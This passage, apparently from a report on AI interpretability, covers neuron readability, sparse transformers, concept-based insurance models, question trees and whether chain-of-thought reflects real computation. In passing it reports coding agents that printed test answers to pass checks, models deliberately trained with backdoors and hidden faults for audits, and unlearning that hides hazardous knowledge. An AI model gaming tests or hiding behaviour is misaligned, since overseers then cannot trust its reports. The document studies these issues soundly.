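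Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right. Her reasoned guess is that crowding occurs in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

Even clean neurons can be too numerous to read. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by little-known researchers. The share of neurons needed to keep the error within the same 2.9 per cent fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger models had many more neurons. A person who spent one second on each neuron would need more than three days for a single token.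 A particular decision may depend on far fewer neurons, since the test measures accuracy on text in general. Still, if these results hold up, the main obstacle to reading large models is more likely to be the amount of computation than the mixing of concepts in each neuron.

### Rewarding the answer and ignoring the method

Training puts little direct pressure on how a network computes its output. A little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves in the residual stream. Suppose one part of the network writes the vector $Ax$ and a later part multiplies it by $B$. Rotate the vector with any matrix $Q$ and let the later part undo the rotation:

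$$(BQ^{-1})(QA)x = BAx$$

The two versions produce identical outputs and get the same training score, even though one might keep "rain" in a single coordinate while the other spreads it over thousands. Rotating neuron activations, however, generally changes the output, because a nonlinear step such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Individual neurons are therefore more likely to mean something, which fits Linsefors's guess.

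Written reasoning has a similar problem when developers reward only the final answer. Experiments in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggest that such training is not enough to ensure that models' reasoning influences their answers more or becomes easier to check. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds experimentally that models switch between languages in their reasoning, more so on harder problems, but tend to give the final answer in the user's language. The proposed explanation, that rewards focus on the answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained, is an inference from how developers train these models.

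Developers can also reward readability. When training its R1 reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. To measure the effect, it trained a smaller, 7-billion-weight model with and without the reward. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually worsened without it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on competition mathematics and lower on programming problems. DeepSeek called the drop slight and showed it in a training curve, but didn't give a number.

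DeepSeek published scores for the full R1 and for R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning alone. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, against 77.9 for R1-Zero. In programming contests, R1 did better than 96.3 per cent of human entrants, and R1-Zero did better than 80.4 per cent. On graduate-level science questions R1 scored lower, 71.5 per cent against 75.8. R1 also had other extra training, so these figures do not isolate how much performance R1 lost by keeping to a consistent language, but they suggest that other improvements could outweigh that loss.

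*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a clearer loss in another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Forcing it to work only in Chinese on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems cut its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction improved its results on fill-in questions from China's university entrance examination. The effect of this sort of readability on performance therefore depends on the task. Its benefit is also limited, because a reader of Chinese can follow working that is all in Chinese, but the working may not reflect why the model gave its answer.

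Rewards for readability can also fail, because a model could learn to write text that scores well for clarity without being clear. The coding agents in Singh and colleagues' study did something similar when they printed test answers in their models' descriptions. Likewise, when DeepSeek trained a model against a helpfulness score, the score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. An alternative is to constrain the network itself, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero, but this also lowers performance.

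### What tuning changes and what it leaves

The later stages of training are much smaller than pretraining, so one might expect them to redirect existing mechanisms more than they build new ones. The evidence so far mostly supports this.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The fine-tuned models had been deliberately trained to have hidden faults. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had learned broadly bad behaviour from narrow training data, or a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Comparing neurons helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. However, models that are simply trained to follow instructions may change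 in different ways.

The same researchers examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods changed the models' answers a great deal but appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work like a backdoor. An insurer's tuned model that no longer mentions a claimant's nationality may therefore still represent it internally, and the insurer could not rule this out from the model's behaviour alone.

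Reinforcement learning can considerably change the reasoning a model writes out. DeepSeek counted words such as "however", "wait" and "mistake" in R1-Zero's chains of thought and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The model learned to write in a more self-correcting style and got better at mathematics over the same period, but word counts cannot identify which internal computations changed.

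None of these studies shows that tuning makes a model's internals harder to interpret. The "John" neuron was easy to interpret, and it came from an instruction-tuned model. But a small change to existing mechanisms can have large effects on behaviour, so an explanation that was correct for the base model may be wrong for the tuned one. An insurer that updates its claims model would have to check its explanations of the model again.

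### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every language model does some of its reasoning in activations. According to Barez and colleagues, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is roughly

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ represents the current token, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other positions in the text, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what its neurons add. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how much the model can compute before it has to produce a token. A chain of thought gets around this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result and start again from the first layer.

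A model loses information when it writes its reasoning as text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits. Not all of those bits are useful, but the gap explains why researchers want models to reason without writing out each step. In one design, the software running the model feeds the final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. In another, the same layers run several times before the model writes anything, so that it can compute for longer on a hard token.

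Both designs could save time, since the model has fewer tokens to write. A vector might also keep several possible answers open, whereas a sentence usually states only one. But if the crash agent weighed the apology against the traffic rule in five rounds of vectors, a claims lawyer could read only the original statement and the final "80 per cent" in its log, not the steps between them.

Researchers had built working versions of both designs by 2025, on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. These experiments are evidence that such models can work, but they are a poor guide to whether the largest models would gain enough to justify the change. It is a conjecture that developers will widely abandon written reasoning. Outsiders generally depend on a closed model's provider to tell them how much of its reasoning happens without being written out.

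### Many partial causes in one run

Agents are also hard to interpret for reasons that would remain even if every neuron were readable. The crash agent's 80 per cent might depend on its standing instructions, the driver's words, a policy document, a clause of traffic law and a note that it saved three steps earlier. Removing the note might change nothing unless the policy document were also missing, so an analyst would have to test the items in combination. Ten items that could each be present or absent would give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. The analyst would also have to repeat each test several times, because language models usually pick their tokens partly at random.

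Methods for tracing a model's internal computation do not yet help much with a long agent run. Barez and colleagues note that most of these methods explain how a model produced one specific token, and that computation over many tokens remains hard to summarise. The largest Gemma 3 model uses an estimated 286,000 neurons per token, so a run of 5,000 tokens would involve about 1.4 billion neuron activations.

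An agent's training also partly explains why it is hard to read, and the log of a run does not record that training. Developers often have a stronger model carry out tasks with software tools, save its sequences of actions, and fine-tune a weaker model to imitate them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, asked whether the weaker model learns what the tools do or only which commands to type. They renamed the tools in 16 test environments, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another. The tools still worked the same way, and the agent still received a full description of each.

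Some of the trained agents failed badly after the renaming. On a simulated shopping site, AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names and about 4 and 3 with the two sets of new names, while GPT-3.5, which lacked this training, improved slightly. When Gu and colleagues changed the command "click" to "press" in another version of the site, a trained agent kept sending "click" even after the site returned a message that only "find" and "press" were valid. Renaming occasionally hurt untrained models too. GPT-5-mini did almost as well with synonyms on the shopping site but scored far lower with symbols, so a fall in score is not always a sign of imitation.

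The fairest comparison uses the same model before and after training. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, averaging the two renamed versions:

| Test | Tool names | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated science experiments | Original | 60.1 | 86.2 |
| Simulated science experiments | Renamed | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| Simulated shopping site | Original | 10.8 | 86.4 |
| Simulated shopping site | Renamed | 13.9 | 82.6 |

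On the science tasks, training added about 26 points with the original command names but only 10 with the new ones, so more than half of the apparent improvement depended on familiar commands. On the shopping site, nearly all of the improvement remained with the new names, which suggests that the model had learned something about the task itself. The original scores alone would not have shown this difference.

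Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for each tool and counted which they used. For each task, they divided the uses of the original name by the uses of the synonym, after adding a small constant to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. If $r_k$ is the ratio for task $k$ and there are $K$ tasks, the agent's overall preference is the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$IR = \sqrt[K]{r_1 \, r_2 \cdots r_K}$$

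A value of 1 means no preference for old names. In a simulated household, a trained AgentLM model scored 15.5 and two untrained models scored about 1. But on the shopping site where AgentLM had failed badly, it scored 1.00. A preference for old names therefore cannot fully explain that failure, and the cause is still unclear.

The preference also changed during training. On database tasks, Qwen3-8B at first improved with the original names and got worse with the new ones, then regained much of the lost performance. A developer who watched only the original score might stop training while the model was still more sensitive to name changes. The crash agent could have the same weakness. An auditor might see in its log that it called "check_policy" at the right moment, but could not tell whether it had used the tool's description or repeated a habit until the insurer renamed the tool.

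### Secrecy

Some opacity is a provider's decision, as with COMPAS. Many commercial language models are both secret and too complicated to follow. A provider can sell access to a model while withholding its weights, training data and standing instructions, and some providers show users only a summary of the chain of thought. They may do so to protect a commercial advantage or to make misuse harder. Checking what a provider has released is enough to establish this cause of opacity.

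Secrecy limits which models outsiders can study. Goodfire's researchers and inneratom-ai examined neurons in open models such as Qwen and Gemma. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, also used open models for their safety tests. Gu and colleagues could compare Qwen and Gemma before and after training them, but they tested OpenAI's models only from the outside. Findings about open models may well apply to closed ones, which probably have similar designs, but an insurer that buys access to a closed model cannot confirm this for the system it uses.

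Disclosure would remove this cause and leave the others, as the openly released Olmo 3 models illustrate.

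## How much performance does a readable model give up?

Researchers have measured what a language system loses when one part of it is made readable. That part may be the connections inside a network, the concepts that lead from a text to a decision, or the series of questions a program asks a model. Some readable systems lose nothing, while others need hundreds of times more computing power. The result depends on which part is made readable and what the researchers compare it with.

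### Removing most of the connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models, trained at OpenAI, in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each neuron connects to only a few others, rather than to many as in an ordinary (dense) network. Spreading a concept over many neurons therefore uses up connections that the network needs for other things.

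The model is trained in the usual way, except that after every update the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix holding 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. Training starts with all the connections and lowers the limit over roughly the first half of the run. The program still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

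These models were trained only on Python code and could not follow instructions. Most could use only 256 tokens of earlier text. To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that require choosing between two possible next tokens. The model must determine which kind of quotation mark should close a piece of text in one task, whether a variable holds a set or a string in another, and whether a list is inside another list in a third.

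For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can do the job. It gives every node (a neuron or another single unit) an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda N$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction error on the task, $N$ is the number of nodes left on, and $\lambda$ sets how much each node counts. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the text at hand. The usual target was an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

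The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit for a task made the model much worse at that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient, at least by this test.

The simplest example is the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the mark is. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the network, an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the current position. The model then predicts the matching mark. A researcher needed about a day to understand a circuit in this detail, and Gao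 and colleagues picked the three circuits they explained because they looked simple.

The circuit for nested lists was more useful because it led to a prediction. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. If the circuit works this way, the model should fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did fail. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than a neat diagram because it could have turned out wrong.

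### What sparsity costs

Making a model sparser at a fixed total size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The wider model spreads its connections across more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer. In this setting, larger models offered a better tradeoff between capability and readability.

But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Training is also inefficient because the program calculates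 updates even for weights that it will set to zero, and many neurons stop responding to any input.

Better software could recover some of this loss. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not recover all of it, because a chip that handles each weight individually needs extra wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and expect that nobody will be able to train a leading model this way.

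They therefore tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with a "bridge" at each layer to convert the activations of one model into those of the other. During training, they penalised errors in this conversion. They also ran inputs through the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and penalised any difference from the dense model's normal output.

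To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models code with a double quotation mark and changed one number in the sparse model, as though the mark were single. When they translated that change into the dense model, it became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models. The dense model keeps its accuracy and speed, but the method requires training a companion model and leaves some doubt about the translation. Gao and colleagues suggest that a companion for a large model might be practical if it covered only a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception, but this is still a proposal.

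### Small circuits that describe the wrong model

A small circuit can do a task without being the one the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Most of the main result held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and two of the sparse models did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to understand.

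Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening about a man, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Switching nodes off changes what a network computes, and with enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a combination that gives almost any simple answer.

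Some nodes also functioned differently before and after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head focused on the person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence in the pruned model.

For an auditor, the most serious problem is that a circuit may predict the wrong behaviour on new inputs. Drori used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people were always of opposite sex. Two rules give the right pronoun in all such sentences: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second name. The rules give different answers when both people are the same sex. On those sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it must mostly have used the first rule.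 Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy, but many of the resulting circuits followed only the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-sex sentences.

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. Unlike OpenAI, he set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and he later thought that averages might have been more faithful. His findings are therefore a reason to check OpenAI's circuits, not proof that they are wrong. Gao and colleagues had warned that their test of faithfulness was imperfect and that a stricter one was much harder to pass.

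In the comments on the post, one person who had run similar experiments was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because they had usually found the opposite, but called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp". Another proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch off and which to leave on, trying to do the most damage. A circuit that passes this test is less likely to be an artifact of the search.

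Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning altogether and examined one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those passages. On new text, they measured how much of the damage disappeared when the weight worked only where the rule said it mattered:

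$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{rule}} - E_{\text{intact}}}{E_{\text{removed}} - E_{\text{intact}}}$$

Each $E$ is the model's prediction error when the weight works only where the rule applies, everywhere, or nowhere. If removing the weight adds 10 units of error and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 2 of them, recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. Rules that applied to more than half of all positions were excluded, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing.

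By their strictest measure, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, as did 9.6 per cent from Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent from two dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to understand, and it doesn't rely on the method that Drori criticised. But about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no short explanation that held up, and a rule of this kind describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

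### Deciding through named concepts

An insurer may not need to follow individual neurons if it knows that a decision rested on permitted reasons, such as a driver running a red light, and not on the driver's nationality. In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) built a model for this purpose. Their task is similar to the invented crash claim. A global insurance company gave them 150,000 written accident statements, each with the share of liability assigned to the insured driver. They sorted the statements into "not liable", "split liability" and "liable" and kept 14,000 of each.

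Two outside firms then labelled sentences in 2,000 other statements with eight concepts that an expert had defined. Four concern the insured vehicle: it was liable, it was not liable, it took defensive action, and it took none. The other four are the same concepts applied to the claimant's vehicle.

The model uses BERT, an older kind of language model that converts text into numbers for classification and does not write answers. BERT turns each sentence of a statement into a list of numbers. For each concept, the model has a prototype, which is the average of the lists for the sentences that people labelled with that concept. It compares every sentence with every prototype using

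$$\text{sim}(z, p) = \log\left(\frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $z$ is the sentence, $p$ is the prototype, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A sentence close to the prototype, at a squared distance of 0.1, scores about 2.4. One at a squared distance of 4 scores about 0.2. For each concept, the model keeps only the score of the best-matching sentence.

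A table of weights turns these eight scores into a decision. The expert first set each weight to +1 or −1. For example, the concept "insured vehicle liable" counts towards the outcome "liable" and against "not liable". Training could change the size of a weight but not its sign, so a closer match to "insured vehicle liable" cannot lower the score for "liable". A claims lawyer can see which sentence matched each concept and whether it counted for or against the driver.

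On the liability statements, accuracy fell from 68.68 per cent for the original black box to 60.75 per cent for the readable model. Kenny and Shah ran the same test on public beer reviews, predicting whether the reviewer gave a high rating, and accuracy fell from 84.16 to 77.41 per cent. They report an overall drop of 7.34 per cent, which is the average of the two drops of 7.93 and 6.75 percentage points. The readable model made about a quarter more mistakes than the black box on the liability statements and over 40 per cent more on the beer reviews.

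Kenny and Shah also tested other versions of the liability model, which help to show what caused the loss of accuracy. BERT read each sentence alone in some versions, and in others it read the whole statement before the program divided it into sentences. Some versions learned their own prototypes without human labels. The figures below for whole-statement reading come from the version that averages the words in each sentence.

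| Prototypes | What BERT reads | Liability accuracy | Correct concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black box) | Whole statement | 68.68% | n/a |
| Learned freely | Whole statement | 69.01% | 12.27% |
| Learned freely | One sentence at a time | 63.29% | 7.27% |
| Human-labelled | Whole statement | 66.28% | 19.77% |
| Human-labelled | One sentence at a time | 60.75% | 45.90% |

Reading one sentence at a time lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points, while using human-labelled concepts lowered it by less than 3. Most of the reported loss therefore came from removing context. But removing context also made the concepts reasonably accurate. When the model could read the whole statement, it ranked the right concept first only about a fifth of the time, compared with one time in eight for a random guess. Kenny and Shah think this is because the numbers for each sentence then also reflect its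 neighbours. An insurer could lose only 2.4 points of accuracy if it accepted concept labels that were usually wrong, but that would defeat the purpose of using a readable model.

The 45.90 per cent is better than it looks, because the two labelling firms agreed only 61.2 per cent of the time. A greater weakness is that "insured vehicle liable" nearly restates the question. Kenny and Shah chose broad concepts because they wanted the model to generalise. As a result, a lawyer learns which sentence counted against the driver but not which traffic rule made it count. More specific concepts would give a better explanation but might reduce accuracy further.

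It is also unclear whether an instruction-tuned model would lose a similar amount. BERT is far smaller than current models, and Kenny and Shah added the concepts to a finished BERT model because their early attempts to train everything together did not work as well.

### Eight adjusters

Kenny and Shah also asked whether the less accurate model could still help people. Eight professional claims adjusters at a global insurer each judged eight real statements. On four of them, the adjuster also saw the model's prediction and a highlight on the sentence that most influenced it.

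The adjusters took an average of 110 seconds per statement with the model's help and 123 seconds without it. Their confidence was 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without. Both differences are small compared with the variation between people. Five adjusters were faster with the model and three were slower. The statistically significant time difference that the study reports is between the adjusters who sped up and those who slowed down. The researchers formed these groups by looking at the times, so a difference between them was almost guaranteed.

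The adjusters made only one mistake in total, on a statement where the model was helping, so the study had little room to show an improvement in accuracy. It also did not include a black-box assistant. Kenny and Shah acknowledge that the prediction alone, without the highlighted sentence, might account for any benefit. The study is some evidence that adjusters can work with such a tool, but it cannot show that readability made up for the lost accuracy.

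### Concepts that carry hidden information

Kenny and Shah's model uses a form of concept bottleneck, a layer that forces a decision to pass through a list of named, human-readable concepts. In the standard design, a person can correct a concept the model got wrong and see how the decision changes. Developers have since extended concept bottlenecks to models that write text, such as CB-LLM and Guide Labs' Steerling-8B.

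A concept's score may carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes as concept leakage. A model trained to make accurate decisions can become more accurate by encoding extra information in the score. For example, the score for "insured vehicle liable" might rise slightly with certain driver names if those names went with higher liability in the training data. The lawyer would see only the permitted concept. Fixing the signs of the weights would not prevent this, because the extra information enters when the model computes the score.

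Most of the evidence that Sinha and Zhang review comes from images. In one study, researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, and the model still gave a value for that concept. Some proposed remedies add unnamed concepts, or a path around the bottleneck, to carry the extra information. These can reduce leakage, but part of the decision then no longer passes through anything a person can read. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs on six weaknesses, and none of the designs dealt with all six.

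The simple final step in such models may reduce performance only a little. In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Hill (2025) took the 4,096 numbers that Llama 2, a small open model with 7 billion weights, computes for a sentence, and used them as inputs to logistic regression, the additive method that did well on the credit data. With enough labelled examples, this beat GPT-4 on 13 of 17 tasks, such as detecting spam or judging the tone of financial news. On most tasks, 60 to 75 examples per category were enough. GPT-4 was given no examples, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

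One exception was the task that needed the most expertise, deciding whether a sentence about central banking favoured higher or lower interest rates. On that task, the simple method reached 63 per cent and GPT-4 reached 67. The method's 4,096 inputs also have no names, so a person can see how much each one counts but not what it represents.

Kenny and Shah's results fit this pattern. The model that learned its own prototypes was as accurate as the black box, but accuracy fell when the prototypes had to match concepts people had chosen. Adding a simple final step to an opaque model seems to barely lower performance, while giving that step's inputs meanings people can check lowers it by several points.

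An insurer could avoid this loss by keeping the original model and training a readable one to imitate it. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, did this with sentence prototypes, and the imitation gave the same answer as the language model 89.6 per cent of the time. Its explanations are post hoc, so in about one case in ten they explain a decision the language model did not make. Even when the answers agree, the two models may have reached them differently.

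### A tree of plain-language questions

Another option is to leave the language model opaque and make the procedure around it readable. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the insurer AXA and several universities, presents the Agentic Classification Tree, a decision tree in which every branching point is a yes-or-no question in plain English. An instruction-tuned model reads the text and answers each question, and a program follows the matching branch. After about three questions, the program reaches an end point that gives the decision.

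The system writes the questions itself, using labelled examples. At each branching point it starts with a deliberately empty question, which asks whether the example belongs to "the positive class" without saying what that is. The language model answers it for every training example, which divides the examples into a "yes" group and a "no" group. The program then measures how mixed each group is with a quantity called Gini impurity:

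$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group that belongs to category $k$. With two categories, $G$ is 0 if everyone in the group has the same label and 0.5 if the group is half and half. The program averages the two groups, weighted by size.

Suppose there are 600 patients, half of them with tuberculosis. A question puts 200 patients in the "yes" group, of whom 180 have the disease, and 400 in the "no" group, of whom 120 have it. The impurities are 0.18 and 0.42, and their weighted average is 0.34. The impurity was 0.5 before the question, so the question has partly separated the patients.

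Next, the language model describes how the misplaced examples in each group differ from the others. A tool called TextGrad uses this feedback to rewrite the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the system keeps the question with the lowest impurity and repeats the whole process within each of the two groups. It stops at a depth of three or four questions, or earlier if a group is pure enough. The model's instructions are to keep questions simple, avoid vague words and use "and" or "or" at most twice.

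In the tuberculosis example, the empty question was almost useless, with an impurity of 0.495. The first rewrite asked about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever, and lowered the impurity to 0.470. The next asked, "Does this example show evidence of coughing up blood?" and lowered it to 0.468. The tree needs several questions because a single one separated the patients poorly. Over the whole study, the trees used five symptoms that medical sources also list for tuberculosis, including fever and swollen lymph nodes, but missed four others, such as chest pain. The task was easier than a real diagnosis because every patient had either tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis.

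### Results depend on the comparison

Grari and colleagues tested the trees on five tasks with four small language models. The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, which usually did best. "Best prompt" is the highest score from three ways of prompting the same model to classify the text directly. For "concept list", the model marked which concepts from a set appeared in each text, and an ordinary decision tree classified the texts from those marks. The last column shows the better score of two older language models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, trained on the same labelled examples.

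| Task | Best prompt | Concept list | Question tree | Fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 65.8% | 75.3% | 82.3% | 90.3% |
| Spam email | 98.2% | 82.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Attempts to evade safety rules | 94.8% | 82.7% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Bank customers who will leave | 57.2% | 59.7% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| Positive or negative film review | 96.8% | 50.0% | 96.3% | 92.7% |

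A readable model appears to perform as well as the prompts or better. The question tree scored more than 16 points higher than the prompts on tuberculosis and half a point lower on film reviews. It scored 8 points lower than the fine-tuned models on tuberculosis and almost 4 points lower on bank customers. The fine-tuned models are the better comparison for an organisation with labelled data, because they show what an opaque system can learn from the same examples. Most of the tests had only 600 cases, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

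The concept list did worse than the question tree on every task. On film reviews, it scored the same as a system that calls every review positive. Its concepts are set before its tree starts to sort the texts, whereas the question tree keeps rewriting its questions until they separate the examples. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding useful concepts, though other versions of the concept list might do better.

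A decision tree that branches on the frequencies of single words, without using a language model, scored 78.8 per cent on tuberculosis, above the question tree's average of 72.8 per cent across the four language models. But the words it branched on included ones like "our" and "any", which do little to explain a prediction. On film reviews, where the meaning depends on context, it scored only 66.8 per cent.

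The loss may shrink as language models improve. With trees three questions deep and 20 rewrites per question, accuracy on tuberculosis rose from 67.2 per cent with the smallest GPT-4.1 model to 76.2 with Mini and 81.8 with the full version. Using TextGrad alone to improve a single prompt gave about 65 per cent with all three. Building that tree with the full GPT-4.1 cost only about 36 dollars, though this was twice as much as improving the single prompt. Using a tree also takes about three model calls per case.

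### What a question tree leaves unread

The sequence of questions is a faithful explanation in one respect, because the program follows the answers. Changing an answer can change the decision, and a patient or driver who objects can point to the step that went wrong.

Each yes or no still comes from a black box, as it does when a model fills in a form before it decides. This matters more for questions of judgment, such as one about a sender's intent in the spam tree, than for questions whose answers a person can easily check against the text, such as whether a patient reports coughing up blood. The model might also answer a different question from the one it was asked. For example, it could recognise tuberculosis from the other symptoms and say "yes" to coughing up blood for a patient who never mentioned it, which would be a form of concept leakage. Comparing the model's individual answers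 with human ones, and not just its final decisions, would catch this.

Despite its name, the finished tree classifies one text and uses no tools. It could replace the step in which the crash agent judges liability, but it would not explain the agent's earlier steps.

### The costs side by side

These studies used different units and different opponents to measure how much performance a readable model loses, so the figures below cannot be ranked. None of the experiments tested an agent that takes actions over many steps.

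| Method | What a person can read | Measured cost | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Individual connections in circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power for similar ability | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights; 20 Python tasks |
| Concept prototypes (Kenny and Shah) | Which sentence matched which concept, and which way it counted | 7.93 points on liability and 6.75 on beer reviews, against the original black box | BERT; 42,000 liability statements |
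| Concept list with a decision tree (Grari and colleagues) | Which concepts the model marked, and the rule that combines them | 13 to 43 points, against fine-tuned models | GPT-4.1 Mini; five tasks |
| Agentic Classification Tree (Grari and colleagues) | Each question and answer on the way to a decision | From 8 points lost to almost 4 gained, against fine-tuned models | GPT-4.1 Mini on five tasks; full GPT-4.1 on two |
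| Logistic regression on a model's internal numbers (Buckmann and Hill) | The weight of each input, but not its meaning | None on 13 of 17 tasks, against GPT-4 without examples | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights; 17 tasks |

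## Does a model's written reasoning explain its decisions?

A person can read a model's chain of thought without sparse weights or a list of concepts, and an agent may write one before every action. The crash agent's log might contain the sentence "the driver turned across oncoming traffic and had a duty to give way". This sentence explains the 80 per cent figure only if it helped to produce it, though a claims lawyer will naturally take it as the reason.

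### When a model needs its working

The main reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful on hard tasks is that a long calculation does not fit into a network's fixed number of layers, so the network has to write out intermediate steps. On an easy question, the network can compute the answer in its activations, and the text it then writes may not affect the result.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the final answer at each cut in three ways: using a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations), forcing the model to answer immediately, and asking a second language model given only the text so far. If the first two methods predict the answer at much earlier cuts than the third, the text lags behind the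 computation.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,280 multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, but the reader could not tell the answer from the text until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's text lagged behind the probe even on hard problems. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on the easier set and 30 per cent on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

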